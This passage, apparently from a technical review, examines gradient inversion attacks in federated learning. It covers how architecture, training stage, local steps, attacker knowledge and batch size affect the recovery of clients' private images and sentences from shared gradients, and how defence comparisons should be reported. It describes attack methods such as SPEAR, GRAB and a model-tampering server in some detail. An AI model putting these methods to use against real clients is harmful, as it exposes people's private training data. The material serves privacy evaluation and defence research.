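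The YOLOv8-nano result nearly went unnoticed because its gradient-matching distance varied by only about $10^{-10}$ between random noise and the true image, too small a difference for single-precision arithmetic to resolve. In single precision the attack returned a uniform image, which an evaluator could have mistaken for resistance to the attack.

Inference mode, which generally favours the attacker, is realistic for some detectors. People usually fine-tune RetinaNet and DETR with frozen BatchNorm layers, which behave as they do in inference mode. YOLOv8-nano, however, normally trains with active BatchNorm.

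### Which architecture and which version of it

Valadi and colleagues attacked five newer image classifiers using one ImageNet photograph at 224 × 224 pixels. They gave the attacker its label and switched off dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. They ran the attack 30 times on each model, from different random starts. Only the attack on Swin-T recovered a partly recognisable picture, with an SSIM of 0.387. The reconstructions from ConvNeXt-T (0.343) and SwinV2-T (0.338) showed only traces of colour, and those from MaxViT-T (0.214) and ViT-B/16 (0.017) were mostly noise.

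They chose the photograph from five candidates because it leaked most on Swin-T, and this choice may exaggerate the gap between Swin-T and the other models. They also excluded attacks with learned image priors, which might do better.

Adapting a model to another dataset can change how much it leaks. Valadi and colleagues reduced the downsampling in the first layers of these classifiers to train them on 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images. The attack could then reconstruct images accurately from Swin-T and SwinV2-T, while the other three models still resisted it. A defence paper that tests "SwinV2" on CIFAR-10 would be using a vulnerable model, and its results would be weak evidence about the standard ImageNet version.

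Smaller changes to the architecture also affect how well the attack works. In tests by Du and colleagues, the attack reached an LPIPS of 0.0044 on a simple convolutional network. Removing the max pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood, lowered it to 0.0000, a near-perfect reconstruction. Shrinking the convolution kernels from 3 × 3 to 1 × 1 raised it to 0.1507, above the 0.1 at which they consider an image unrecognisable. Depth can matter more than batch size. Guo and colleagues got worse reconstructions from a single image on ResNet-50 than from a batch of 64 on ResNet-18.

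### Early or late in training

Many attack papers use an untrained model, which usually leaks more than a trained one. In the 2023 conference version of *More than Enough is Too Much*, Wang and colleagues report that the code for the 2019 attack and several successors also replaces PyTorch's default starting weights. PyTorch draws each weight at random between $-1/\sqrt{k}$ and $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs to the layer. The attack code draws from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, which is a range 16 times wider for a layer with 1,024 inputs.

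Wang and colleagues ran the 2019 attack on CIFAR-10 images under three conditions, with three random starts each. With the wide starting weights it could recover the image, but only from some of the starts. With PyTorch's default weights the pictures were very noisy, and with a trained model they were hardly recognisable. (The abstract lists a narrow spread of starting weights among the things that help the attacker, which is the reverse of what the experiments found.)

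The starting weights can also change how much noise a defence adds. Wang and colleagues' own defence, Outpost, sets its noise according to the variance of each layer's weights. In the example above, the wide range makes that variance 256 times larger, so the choice that strengthens the attack also makes Outpost add more noise, while a defence with a fixed noise level adds the same amount.

Guo and colleagues also found that a trained ResNet-18 leaked less than an untrained one. Their explanation is that different images produce more similar gradients in a trained model, so matching the gradient is less useful for identifying the image that produced it.

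The most detailed evidence on timing comes from Du and colleagues, who trained nine models on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and ran Inverting Gradients in every round. Leakage was greatest in the early rounds. On VGG-11, an older convolutional network, PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about round 15. They conclude that these attacks work only early in training.

Training often protects the data, but an evaluator can't assume that it does for a particular model and attack. Geiping and colleagues reconstructed ImageNet photographs from trained networks, although with the favourable normalisation described above. On LeNet, which has no BatchNorm layers, their attack worked as well after training as before.

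### Several local steps in one update

All the attacks so far see the gradient from one step. In federated averaging the client takes several. With plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, two steps on batches $b_1$ and $b_2$ take the model from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_2$, and

$$\frac{\theta_0 - \theta_2}{\eta} = \nabla L(\theta_0; b_1) + \nabla L(\theta_1; b_2)$$

The server has $\theta_0$ and $\theta_2$ but not $\theta_1$, the model between the two steps. If it treats the whole sum as a gradient at $\theta_0$, it ignores that the second term was computed at $\theta_1$. Wang and colleagues point out that with momentum, weight decay or changing learning rates, the server can't recover even this sum by dividing the update by $\eta$. It can instead simulate the client's training on the guessed data and compare the resulting update with the real one, but this requires the client's training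 settings.

Du and colleagues measured the effect on four CIFAR-10 images that the client used together at every step. They tried one attack that searches over pixels and another that searches with an image generator. The entries are LPIPS, where lower means a better reconstruction:

| Local steps | Pixel search | Generator search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0189 | 0.0750 |
| 2 | 0.1231 | 0.0952 |
| 4 | 0.1499 | 0.1554 |
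| 6 | 0.1921 | 0.1607 |
| 8 | 0.2522 | 0.1984 |

One extra step pushed the pixel search past their 0.1 limit. Pixel search was clearly the better attack after one step but clearly the worse one after eight, so an evaluator who picks the strongest attack on single-step gradients may pick the wrong one for federated averaging.

In a second experiment, the client trained on its data in batches of four. After ten batches, the pixel search reached 0.1426 when the attacker knew the client's batch size and other training settings, and 0.1445 when it didn't. Ten batches contain 40 images, and the attack is harder partly because there are more images, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the steps.

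Guo and colleagues found that the attacker's knowledge mattered much more. On CIFAR-100, with two passes over the data in batches of 16, Inverting Gradients reached 15.17 decibels when the server simulated the client's training with the right settings, 13.67 when it used the wrong settings, and 11.62 when it treated the update as a single gradient. With five passes, the figures were 14.85, 12.22 and 11.03.

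The size of the client's steps may explain the disagreement. If the model barely moves between steps, the update is close to one large gradient, and simulating the steps adds little. Guo and colleagues' results also probably contain a copying error, because for the server with the wrong settings, the scores for one pass are identical at batch sizes 1 and 16 on all three metrics. The general pattern doesn't depend on those entries.

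### Whether to favour the attacker

There is a good case for assuming a well-informed attacker. Huang and colleagues gave the attacker both the batch's statistics and the labels in their main comparison of defences, because a defence that survives a well-informed attacker should also survive a less informed one. For the same reason, Valadi and colleagues' failed attacks on single images are more informative than failures under conditions harder for the attacker would be.

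The objection to assuming a well-informed attacker is that clients may then give up accuracy for protection they don't need. For batches of 32, Huang and colleagues had to combine InstaHide with 90% pruning to make images almost unrecognisable to such an attacker, which lowered accuracy by about seven points. Against an attacker without the batch's statistics, InstaHide alone seemed to be enough, and it lowered accuracy by about three points.

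Generous assumptions can also change which defence comes first. An appendix to the same paper gives average LPIPS for 50 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 32, with and without the batch's statistics. Higher values now mean better protection:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attacker has the statistics | Attacker lacks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.37% | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Pruning, 99% | 88.61% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
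| Pruning, 99.9% | 83.58% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| MixUp, four images | 92.31% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| InstaHide, four images | 90.04% | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Against the well-informed attacker, MixUp protects barely better than no defence, and worse than both levels of pruning. When the attacker lacks the statistics, MixUp protects better than both, and it also has higher accuracy. The ranking also reverses for the best-rebuilt single image. With the statistics, its LPIPS is 0.48 under 99% pruning and 0.31 under MixUp. Without them, it is 0.41 under pruning and 0.63 under MixUp. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that MixUp alone is probably not a practical defence therefore depends on the information they gave the attacker.

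A likely reason is that the attacker still has to unmix the images recovered from the gradients, so errors in the recovery spoil the unmixing. To help with the unmixing, the attacker also got gradients from 20 passes over the data, the identity of the images in each mixture and their weights in it. Nobody would have that last piece of information in real federated learning, and none of it would help in attacking pruning. So even within one table, the attacker had more information about some defences than others.

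Under realistic conditions, the attack may fail even without a defence, which leaves nothing to compare. Du and colleagues faced this problem when they tested defences in what they call a practical system. Ordinary clients had 500 examples and took 50 steps per round, but to help the attack, they gave the client under attack only ten examples in a single batch and had it take one step. Wang and colleagues handled the problem better by testing Outpost both in a production-like setting and in a simplified one where the attack is strongest.

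Researchers also disagree about which conditions are realistic. Valadi and colleagues argue that modern, well-tuned vision models mostly resist these attacks, but they warn that medical imaging often uses small convolutional networks, low resolutions and pre-activation designs, all close to the set-ups they found vulnerable. A hospital could therefore reasonably consider these conditions realistic even if a phone company would not.

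To support a ranking, the attacker must have the same information and face the same model under every defence, and the paper must state both. It must report the normalisation mode, whether running averages leave the client, and whether the attacker knows the labels. It must also report the exact architecture, the starting weights or training round, the number of local steps and the client's optimiser. If attacking one defence requires extra information, as with MixUp, the paper should say so beside that defence's score and give a second score for the attack without that information. If the generous and realistic settings rank the defences differently, the paper should report both rankings.

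## How does batch size change the attacker's task?

An attack's success also depends on how many examples the client's gradient combines. Guo and colleagues recommend larger batches as a defence in their own right. Larger batches make most attacks harder, but some attacks still work well on them, and no batch size guarantees that every example is safe.

### From one input to a mixture

The calculation that recovers the input to a fully connected layer also shows what a larger batch changes. Suppose a batch has $B$ examples with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_B$. Let $\delta_i$ be one neuron's error signal for example $i$, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's output before the activation function. The gradient adds up the examples' contributions, so the neuron's row of the weight gradient is $\sum_i \delta_i x_i$ and its bias gradient is $\sum_i \delta_i$. Dividing the first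 by the second gives

$$u = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\, x_i}{\sum_i \delta_i}$$

With one example, the error signal cancels and $u$ is the input. With more examples, $u$ is a mixture of the inputs, weighted by their error signals. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 10 and their error signals are 0.3 and 0.1, the weight gradient is $0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.6$ and the bias gradient is $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$, so the attacker gets $1.6 / 0.4 = 4$. Neither input is 4, and countless other pairs would give the same result. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them doesn't change $u$, because it shrinks both gradients by the same factor.

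The weights in the mixture (here 0.75 and 0.25) always add up to 1. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses this property in an attack. The weights can also be negative. If the second error signal were −0.1, the result would be −2, outside the range of the two inputs.

Sometimes the mixture contains only one input. Many networks use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. If ReLU sets a neuron's output to zero for an example, the neuron's error signal for that example is also zero, and the example drops out of both sums. An attacker can therefore recover an image exactly from the gradients of a neuron that only that image activates.

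How often this happens depends on how many neurons each example activates. If each example activates a neuron with probability $a$, independently of the others, the chance that exactly one example in a batch of $B$ activates it is $Ba(1-a)^{B-1}$. With $a = 0.5$, about the usual value before training, this chance is 3% for a batch of 8 and less than one in a hundred million for a batch of 32. With $a = 0.05$, it is 33% for a batch of 32, so the same batch size can protect one layer almost completely and leave another exposed.

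### Why counting unknowns doesn't explain the difficulty

A batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images contains $32 \times 3 \times 32 \times 32 = 98{,}304$ pixel values. The gradient of ResNet-18 has about 11 million entries, which gives the attacker more than a hundred equations for each unknown pixel value. That would be enough to recover the batch if only the number of equations mattered.

Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*. They attacked ViT-Small, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Their clients fine-tuned it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This reduced the gradient from about 21 million entries to 3.5 million, still over a thousand for each value in one CIFAR-10 image. Yet GIAS, the generator attack from 2021, averaged only 15.77 decibels on single images.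 Badiya and colleagues point out that gradients depend on images in a highly non-linear way, and that very different images can produce nearly the same gradient.

A larger batch makes reconstruction harder because the attacker sees only the sum of the examples' gradients, so an error in one reconstruction can offset an error in another. The search also has more local minima where it can get stuck. A common failure is to reconstruct one image twice and miss another.

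Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of values per image. But the bound is weak evidence that larger batches protect individual images. The proof assumes that the attacker's objective is strongly convex, with only one lowest point, but real objectives can have several because swapping two images with the same label leaves the gradient unchanged. The bound also applies to the total error across the batch, measured as the length of one vector. That length grows with the square root of the number of pixels even if the average error per pixel, which PSNR is based on, stays the same.

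### When examples share a label

Larger batches are also more likely to contain several examples of the same class. If all classes are equally likely, the probability that four CIFAR-10 images all have different labels is

$$\frac{10 \times 9 \times 8 \times 7}{10^4} = 0.504$$

The same calculation gives the other probabilities of having no repeated label:

| Batch size | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
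|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.941 | 0.994 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.750 | 0.972 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.282 | 0.886 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.606 |
| 64 | 0 | less than 0.00000000001 | 0.127 |

With ten classes, any batch of more than ten images must repeat a label. Real clients often have many examples of some classes and few of others, which makes repeats more likely.

Repeated labels interfere with the usual way of reading labels from the gradient. Let $c_n$ be the number of examples of class $n$ in the batch, and $\bar p_n$ the average probability that the model gives to that class. The last layer's bias gradient for the class is

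$$g_n = \bar p_n - \frac{c_n}{B}$$

With one example, $g_n$ is negative only for the true class. With several, a negative value shows that the class is present but not how many examples it has, and a class can be present even when $g_n$ is positive. Suppose a batch of 32 contains one truck, which the model classifies correctly with probability 0.9, and the model gives the other 31 images an average truck probability of 0.05. The truck probabilities add up to 2.45, which is more than the number of trucks, so $g_n$ is positive and an attacker relying on its sign misses the truck.

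An attacker who knew $\bar p_n$ could solve for the count. In an untrained ten-class model, $\bar p_n$ is close to 0.1, so a gradient value of −0.15 in a batch of 8 implies $8 \times (0.1 + 0.15) = 2$ examples. After training, the attacker has to estimate $\bar p_n$, and errors in the estimate matter more in large batches because the attacker multiplies them by $B$. Trying every possible set of counts soon becomes impractical. There are only 31 ways to divide a batch of 32 that contains both classes of a two-class task, but about 20 million if it contains all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

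Shared labels also make the image search harder, even when the attacker knows them. Guo and colleagues compared the gradients of individual images with the gradient of a batch of four. When all four images had the same label, each image's gradient had a cosine similarity of at least 0.945 to the batch's. The search could therefore closely match the batch's gradient with four copies of any one image, without finding the other three. When the labels all differed, the one image they compared had a similarity of −0.03.

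They then ran Inverting Gradients on batches of four CIFAR-10 images. PSNR was 19.95 decibels when two images shared a label, 18.36 with three and 14.03 with four. They report 22.03 when all the labels differed, but all three metrics for that case are identical to their results for single images, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The decline from two shared labels to four doesn't depend on the 22.03 figure.

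### How much batch size matters in practice

Guo and colleagues also ran Inverting Gradients on an untrained ResNet-18 at several batch sizes. These are the average PSNR scores in decibels for 64 images from each dataset:

| Dataset | Batch of 1 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.03 | 12.59 | 12.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.39 | 16.72 | 14.99 |
| ImageNet | 15.75 | 12.32 | 12.17 |

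CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so the attacker has the same number of unknowns in both cases, but at batch size 32 the scores differ by more than four decibels. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to repeated labels, which their CIFAR-100 and ImageNet selections do not contain. A random batch of 64 CIFAR-100 images would almost always contain repeated labels, so the score of 14.99 is probably too high for an ordinary client.

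The scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had little further to fall after batch size 32, so the small drop from 32 to 64 doesn't mean that batch size stops mattering at 32. CIFAR-10's pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a plain image in the dataset's average colour would score about 12 decibels.

The table suggests that increasing the resolution and increasing the batch size hurt the attack by similar amounts when they add the same number of pixels. Going from one CIFAR-100 image to one ImageNet image multiplies the number of pixels by 49 and lowers PSNR by 5.6 decibels. Going from one CIFAR-100 image to 32 multiplies it by 32 and lowers PSNR by 4.7 decibels. This comparison is rough, since the datasets differ in other ways. Guo and colleagues conclude that resolution matters more than batch size, because doubling the resolution of ImageNet pictures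 hurt the attack more than doubling the batch. But doubling the height and width quadruples the number of pixels, while doubling the batch only doubles it.

Badiya and colleagues tested batches of 1, 4, 16 and 32 on their LoRA-tuned vision transformer. They compared ordinary GIAS with a version in which the server adds trainable positional embeddings to the model's layers. These parameters encode where each patch belongs in the image, and their gradients help the attacker put the patches in order. The scores are PSNR in decibels, with the CelebA face photographs at 64 × 64 pixels:

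| Batch size | GIAS, CelebA | Modified model, CelebA | Modified model, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.48 | 22.44 | 25.91 |
| 4 | 11.00 | 17.25 | 20.97 |
| 16 | 10.80 | 12.79 | 13.71 |
| 32 | 10.63 | 11.89 | 11.83 |

Ordinary GIAS did badly even on single faces, so its scores barely changed with batch size. The modified version's score fell by more than ten decibels as batch size rose from 1 to 32, and most of its advantage over ordinary GIAS was gone by batch size 16. An evaluator who tested only ordinary GIAS could wrongly conclude that batch size hardly matters.

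Badiya and colleagues call this server honest-but-curious because it follows the protocol and the added embeddings slightly improve accuracy. It would not qualify under the rules Geiping and colleagues set in 2020, which don't allow the server to redesign the model to suit the attack.

The same paper gives evidence that summing gradients across clients affects the attack much as a larger batch does. When secure aggregation combined gradients from four clients with one CIFAR-10 image each, the modified attack reached an SSIM of 0.593, compared with 0.628 for one client with a batch of four. With four images per client, it reached 0.247, compared with 0.244 for one client with a batch of 16. An evaluation of secure aggregation should therefore count all the examples in the sum, not just one client's.

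### Text in large batches

Text attacks can still recover a lot from batches of over a hundred. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) proposes GRAB, an attack that alternates between adjusting the numerical representations of the words to match the gradient and rearranging the recovered words. Feng and colleagues tested it on BERT, a language model, using sentences that were mostly five to nine words long. Dropout was on, and the client kept the word embeddings fixed.

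They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures overlap with the original text on a scale from 0 to 100. The score for single words fell from 87.7 at batch size 1 to 54.9 at 32, 45.2 at 64 and 39.7 at 128. The score for pairs of adjacent words fell faster, from 64.3 to 26.7, 19.3 and 13.6 at the same batch sizes. In large batches, the attack therefore recovers many of the words but less of the sentences' meaning.

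These scores probably understate the effect of batch size. Feng and colleagues compared each original sentence with every reconstruction in the batch and kept the best match. A batch of 128 therefore gives 128 chances to match a short sentence full of common words. Scoring unrelated sentences the same way would have shown how much overlap arises by chance.

GRAB scored 53.8 on single words at batch size 32 without the labels or the exact sentence lengths, almost the same as with both. The main task had only two classes, which makes labels easier to guess, but GRAB also scored 51.3 on a ten-class task without the labels.

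If a client trains its word embeddings, the server can read which words a batch contains directly from the gradient, whatever the batch size. Each word or word fragment has its own row in the embedding table, and only the rows that the batch uses have a non-zero gradient. But a larger batch makes it harder to tell which sentence each word came from.

### Attacks that use the rank of the gradient

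A larger batch mixes more inputs, but every neuron in a fully connected layer mixes the same ones. Let $d_i$ be the column of all the neurons' error signals for example $i$. The layer's weight gradient is

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{B} d_i\, x_i^\top$$

Each term has rank one, so $G$ has rank at most $B$, and each of its rows is a combination of the $B$ private inputs. If the client adds no noise and the batch is small compared with the layer, the attacker can usually read the batch size from the rank.

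The rank also explains why the number of gradient entries was misleading. When a layer with 512 neurons receives 32 CIFAR-10 images, its weight gradient has about 1.6 million entries, but a matrix of this size with rank 32 depends on only 113,664 independent numbers. The pixels and error signals together make 114,688 unknowns, which is 1,024 more. That difference is the number of entries in a 32 × 32 matrix, and an attacker who finds this matrix can separate the images exactly.

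Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, find it by using the zeros that ReLU creates:

1. Factor $G$ into $LR$, where $L$ has $B$ columns and $R$ has $B$ rows. The unknown matrix $Q$ turns these factors into the real ones: $LQ$ contains the error signals and $Q^{-1}R$ the inputs.
2. Pick $B-1$ neurons at random and find the direction $q$ for which their rows of $L$ all give zero. If some example activated none of these neurons, $q$ is normally that example's column of $Q$, up to its scale.
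3. Compute $Lq$. If $q$ is correct, this is one example's list of error signals, and in an untrained network about half of them are zero. A wrong $q$ gives few zeros, so the attacker discards it.
4. Repeat until there are enough candidates, choose the $B$ that fit together best, and use the bias gradient to find their scales. Then check that the recovered inputs reproduce the observed gradient.

Dimitrov and colleagues recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet pictures exactly, without the usual blur of large-batch reconstructions. Each batch took around a minute, and the networks were fully connected ReLU networks with up to nine layers and up to 2,000 neurons per layer.

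The limit comes from step 2. If half the neurons are inactive for each example, the chance that a random draw is useful is about $B/2^{B-1}$, which is one in 26,000 for a batch of 20, one in 670,000 for 25 and one in 11 trillion for 50. Dimitrov and colleagues prove that much larger batches are still recoverable with high probability, given exponential time. Large batches therefore protect against SPEAR by increasing the computation it needs, and a better algorithm could weaken that protection. Bouros and Liavas report that a 2025 successor, SPEAR++, already scales better.

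SPEAR recovers private images only if the network starts with a fully connected layer, but most image classifiers start with a convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every small patch of an image, so each patch counts as a separate input. With 3 × 3 kernels and three colour channels, a patch has only 27 values, while even a CIFAR-10 image has about a thousand patches, so the rank limit rules out nothing. When the fully connected layer comes later in the network, the attacker recovers the features fed into that layer and still has to rebuild the image from them.

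In language models, each word or word fragment counts as an input. Bouros and Liavas describe DAGER as extending the idea to text. Because the vocabulary is fixed, an attacker using DAGER can test which entries fit the gradient. But long sentences use up the available rank quickly. According to Badiya and colleagues, when the client uses LoRA, DAGER works only if the number of word fragments is no larger than the LoRA rank.

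### Using the rank without exact recovery

Bouros and Liavas use the same structure to guide an ordinary search. They estimate the space that contains the private inputs and add a penalty to Inverting Gradients for guesses outside it. They do the same for the inputs to later layers. The method doesn't require the zeros that ReLU produces, so it also works with other activation functions.

They trained networks with three fully connected layers, 512 neurons in each hidden layer, and Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. Tiny-ImageNet contains 64 × 64 pictures in 200 classes. They attacked five batches of each size and compared their method with Inverting Gradients and the Cocktail Party Attack, which separates the mixed inputs with a technique developed for overlapping signals, such as voices. The scores below are LPIPS, where lower means a better reconstruction.

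| Dataset and attack | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Inverting Gradients | 0.153 | 0.481 | 0.574 | 0.599 |
| CIFAR-10, Cocktail Party | 0.163 | 0.305 | 0.523 | 0.580 |
| CIFAR-10, subspace penalty | 0.087 | 0.139 | 0.481 | 0.581 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Inverting Gradients | 0.115 | 0.329 | 0.406 | 0.556 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Cocktail Party | 0.156 | 0.229 | 0.274 | 0.394 |
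| Tiny-ImageNet, subspace penalty | 0.054 | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.331 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the new attack did better on a batch of 128 than Inverting Gradients did on a batch of 16. Every attack got worse as batches grew, but one attack may still succeed at a batch size where another fails. Part of the gap between the attacks may come from tuning, because Bouros and Liavas took the older attacks' settings from the original papers.

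The activation function mattered as much as the batch size. With ordinary ReLU on Tiny-ImageNet, the new attack scored 0.563 on batches of 64, while Cocktail Party scored 0.230. At most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to estimate that layer's space.

They also attacked VGG-16, a convolutional network, and scored the recovered features by their cosine similarity to the real ones. Cocktail Party's score fell only from 0.948 at batch size 16 to 0.919 at 256. For the version of the new attack that keeps the guess strictly inside the estimated space, the score fell from 0.922 to 0.614 when the attack had to infer the labels, but only from 0.998 to 0.957 when it was given them. Much of this attack's difficulty with large batches therefore came from the missing labels.

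### Guessing the wrong batch size

An attacker may not know the exact batch size, especially if noise hides the rank. Bouros and Liavas tested wrong guesses on CIFAR-10 with a ReLU network. For a true batch of 16, their attack scored 0.161 with the correct size, 0.236 when it assumed 12, and 0.034 when it assumed 32, where lower is better for the attacker. Guessing too high helped because the attack could rebuild one image twice and still have room for the others.

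The benefit of overestimating the batch size shrank for larger batches. With 64 images, assuming there were 96 improved the score only from 0.206 to 0.200. With 128, assuming 160 worsened it slightly, from 0.474 to 0.483.

The gains for small batches are probably overstated, because the evaluators kept only the best 16 of the 32 reconstructions. They argue that an attacker could easily spot and discard the bad ones. This is plausible for images of pure noise, but choosing the better of two similar reconstructions is harder without the originals. Still, hiding the exact batch size seems to offer little protection, since a rough overestimate works about as well.

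### When batch size makes little difference

Some attacks give similar results at any batch size because they barely use the gradient. Guo and colleagues found that GGL, which searches only the latent code of an image generator, produced pictures of similar quality from batches of 1, 32 and 64. When they replaced the real gradient with random noise, GGL still produced plausible pictures of the right class as long as it was given the label. Stable results across batch sizes therefore do not prove that an attack recovers private images from large batches.

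A server that tampers with the model can recover real images from large batches. Robbing the Fed, an attack from 2022, adds a layer whose neurons respond to different levels of a property such as brightness. Subtracting the gradients of neighbouring neurons isolates any image that is the only one in the range between their levels. With 1,000 ranges, Guo and colleagues recovered all 64 CIFAR-10 images exactly when the client sent a separate gradient for each image, and 60 when it sent one gradient for the whole batch. A client that relies on large batches for protection also has to check the model it receives, because it could detect the extra layer.

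## Which batch size should a comparison report?

Most attacks weaken as the batch grows, so the batch size largely determines how much leakage a defence has left to prevent. Some evaluators attack one example at a time because that is easiest for the attacker. Others prefer batches of 16, 32 or more, arguing that real clients don't send the gradient of a single example.

The main tests in *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) use the worst case for a defence, in which the client takes one step on one example in the first round of training. The paper calls this setting "ideal for the adversary and most challenging for the defender". Valadi and colleagues also consider a single example the most favourable batch for an attacker, and *CENSOR* (2025) also describes it that way. *CENSOR* proposes an orthogonal-gradient defence and also tests it on batches of four.

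Huang and colleagues call a batch size of 1 unrealistic, and 16 and 32 small but realistic. They trained their own models with batches of 128, four times the largest batch they attacked. Their results also show that batch size affects how much pruning a client needs. An undefended batch of 16 had an average LPIPS of 0.45, where higher means less leakage. To reach that score on single images, a client would have to prune between 95% and 99% of the gradient.

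### Surviving the easiest case and ranking first in it

Write $s_d(B)$ for the protection score of defence $d$ at batch size $B$, with higher values meaning less leakage. The worst-case argument needs

$$s_d(B) \ge s_d(1)$$

for every larger $B$. If this holds, a defence that protects single examples also protects batches. But a ranking of defences needs a stronger condition. Whenever $s_d(1) > s_{d'}(1)$, it must also be true that $s_d(B) > s_{d'}(B)$. Two defences can both get safer as batches grow and still change places, if one improves faster.

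Huang and colleagues' 2021 comparison is a good test, because they attacked the same 50 CIFAR-10 images at three batch sizes. The attacker knew the labels and the batch's BatchNorm statistics. These are the average LPIPS scores:

| Defence | Batch of 1 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pruning, 90% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Pruning, 99% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
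| MixUp, four images | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| MixUp, six images | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| MixUp, four images, with 90% pruning | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| InstaHide, four images | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On single images, MixUp with six images protects clearly better than 90% pruning, but in batches of 16 it does much worse than pruning, and worse than no defence. An evaluator who tested only single images would therefore wrongly recommend MixUp over pruning to a client with batches of 16.

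However, the scores for batches of 16 are doubtful because the paper's appendix contradicts them. In the appendix, MixUp with six images scores 0.49 and 90% pruning scores 0.46, but the MixUp score is probably one of those copied from batches of 32.

The two tables agree for batches of 32, where MixUp with six images is again behind 90% pruning, but only by 0.03. This gap is smaller than the standard deviation of individual image scores, which is 0.10 under MixUp and 0.07 under pruning. Fifty images make only one full batch of 32, and images in the same batch share a gradient, so the result comes from very few independent attacks. The table gives good evidence that MixUp's advantage over pruning disappears in larger batches, but weaker evidence that pruning becomes better.

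Every defence in the table helps less at batch size 32 than at batch size 1. InstaHide's advantage over no defence falls from 0.39 to 0.24, and that of 99% pruning falls from 0.33 to 0.13. InstaHide stays ahead of both levels of pruning at all three batch sizes, so part of a ranking from single-image tests can be correct.

### Why MixUp might lose its advantage

Huang and colleagues don't explain the pattern, so what follows is inference. They argue in their appendix that mixing $k$ images has about the same effect as multiplying the batch size by $k$. If so, MixUp with six images should make one image about as hard to recover as an undefended batch of six. The results roughly fit, since MixUp scores 0.46 on single images and an undefended batch of 16 scores 0.45. Undefended leakage hardly changes between batch sizes of 16 and 32, so multiplying a batch of 32 by six may add little protection.

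This would explain why MixUp's benefit shrinks, but not why it turns negative at batch size 16. The extra decoding step might be responsible. To unmix the images, the attacker combines gradients from 20 passes over the data, which partly cancels errors that differ between passes. The attacker recovers an undefended image from a single gradient, without this cancellation. If larger batches mainly add errors that differ between passes, decoding would remove many of them.

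But InstaHide also needs decoding, and its scores don't dip at batch size 16. It is hard to see why decoding would help so much at 16 and so little at 32. An error in the MixUp results for batches of 16 is at least as likely. The reversal also depends on what the attacker knows. When the attacker lacks the BatchNorm statistics, MixUp with six images scores 0.71 in batches of 16, well above the 0.51 for 90% pruning.

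Attacking batches of one doesn't always take the least computation either. In Huang and colleagues' estimate, an attacker who wants one image protected by InstaHide has to recover the client's whole dataset by inverting the gradient of every batch over 50 passes. They estimate that this takes 934 GPU hours for 5,000 images in batches of 128. They also say that batch size hardly affects the time per attack, so their formula gives about 65,000 hours for batches of one. Attacks on single images would probably run somewhat faster than this assumes, but there would be 128 times as many of them.

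### Defences whose strength depends on the batch

Some defences get stronger or weaker as the batch grows, even when their settings stay the same. Suppose a client averages the gradients of $B$ examples and adds noise $\varepsilon$ of a fixed scale:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i + \varepsilon$$

If the client averages the gradients, each example contributes only $g_i/B$, so the same noise is 16 times larger relative to one example's contribution in a batch of 16 than in a batch of 1. If the client sums them, this ratio doesn't change with batch size. Pruning at a fixed rate removes the same entries in both cases. A comparison of noise and pruning therefore has to state whether the client sums or averages.

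The NODE defence in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) avoids this dependence. It adds noise at right angles to the gradient and scales the noise in proportion to the gradient's length, so the cosine similarity between the true and the sent gradient stays at a fixed value, such as 0.2.

SVDefense depends on the batch in a different way. The client splits each layer's gradient matrix into components by singular value decomposition, and keeps the largest ones until their share of the total squared size exceeds a threshold

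$$\mathcal{T} = 1 - e^{-\beta e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the entropy of the components' shares in layer $l$, which is higher when the shares are more even, and $\beta$ is a setting, 0.3 by default. With one example, the gradient of a fully connected layer has rank one, so it has a single component. The entropy is zero, the threshold is zero, and the client keeps that component, which is the entire gradient. SVDefense therefore leaves this layer unprotected in a single-example test. If a batch of 16 gave 16 equal components, the threshold would be about 0.56, and the client would keep ten and drop six.

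Luo and colleagues still report strong protection on single CIFAR-10 images, where PSNR falls from 23.9 to 12.5 decibels. In their ResNet-18, that protection must come from the other layers, because one image can produce a convolutional gradient of higher rank.

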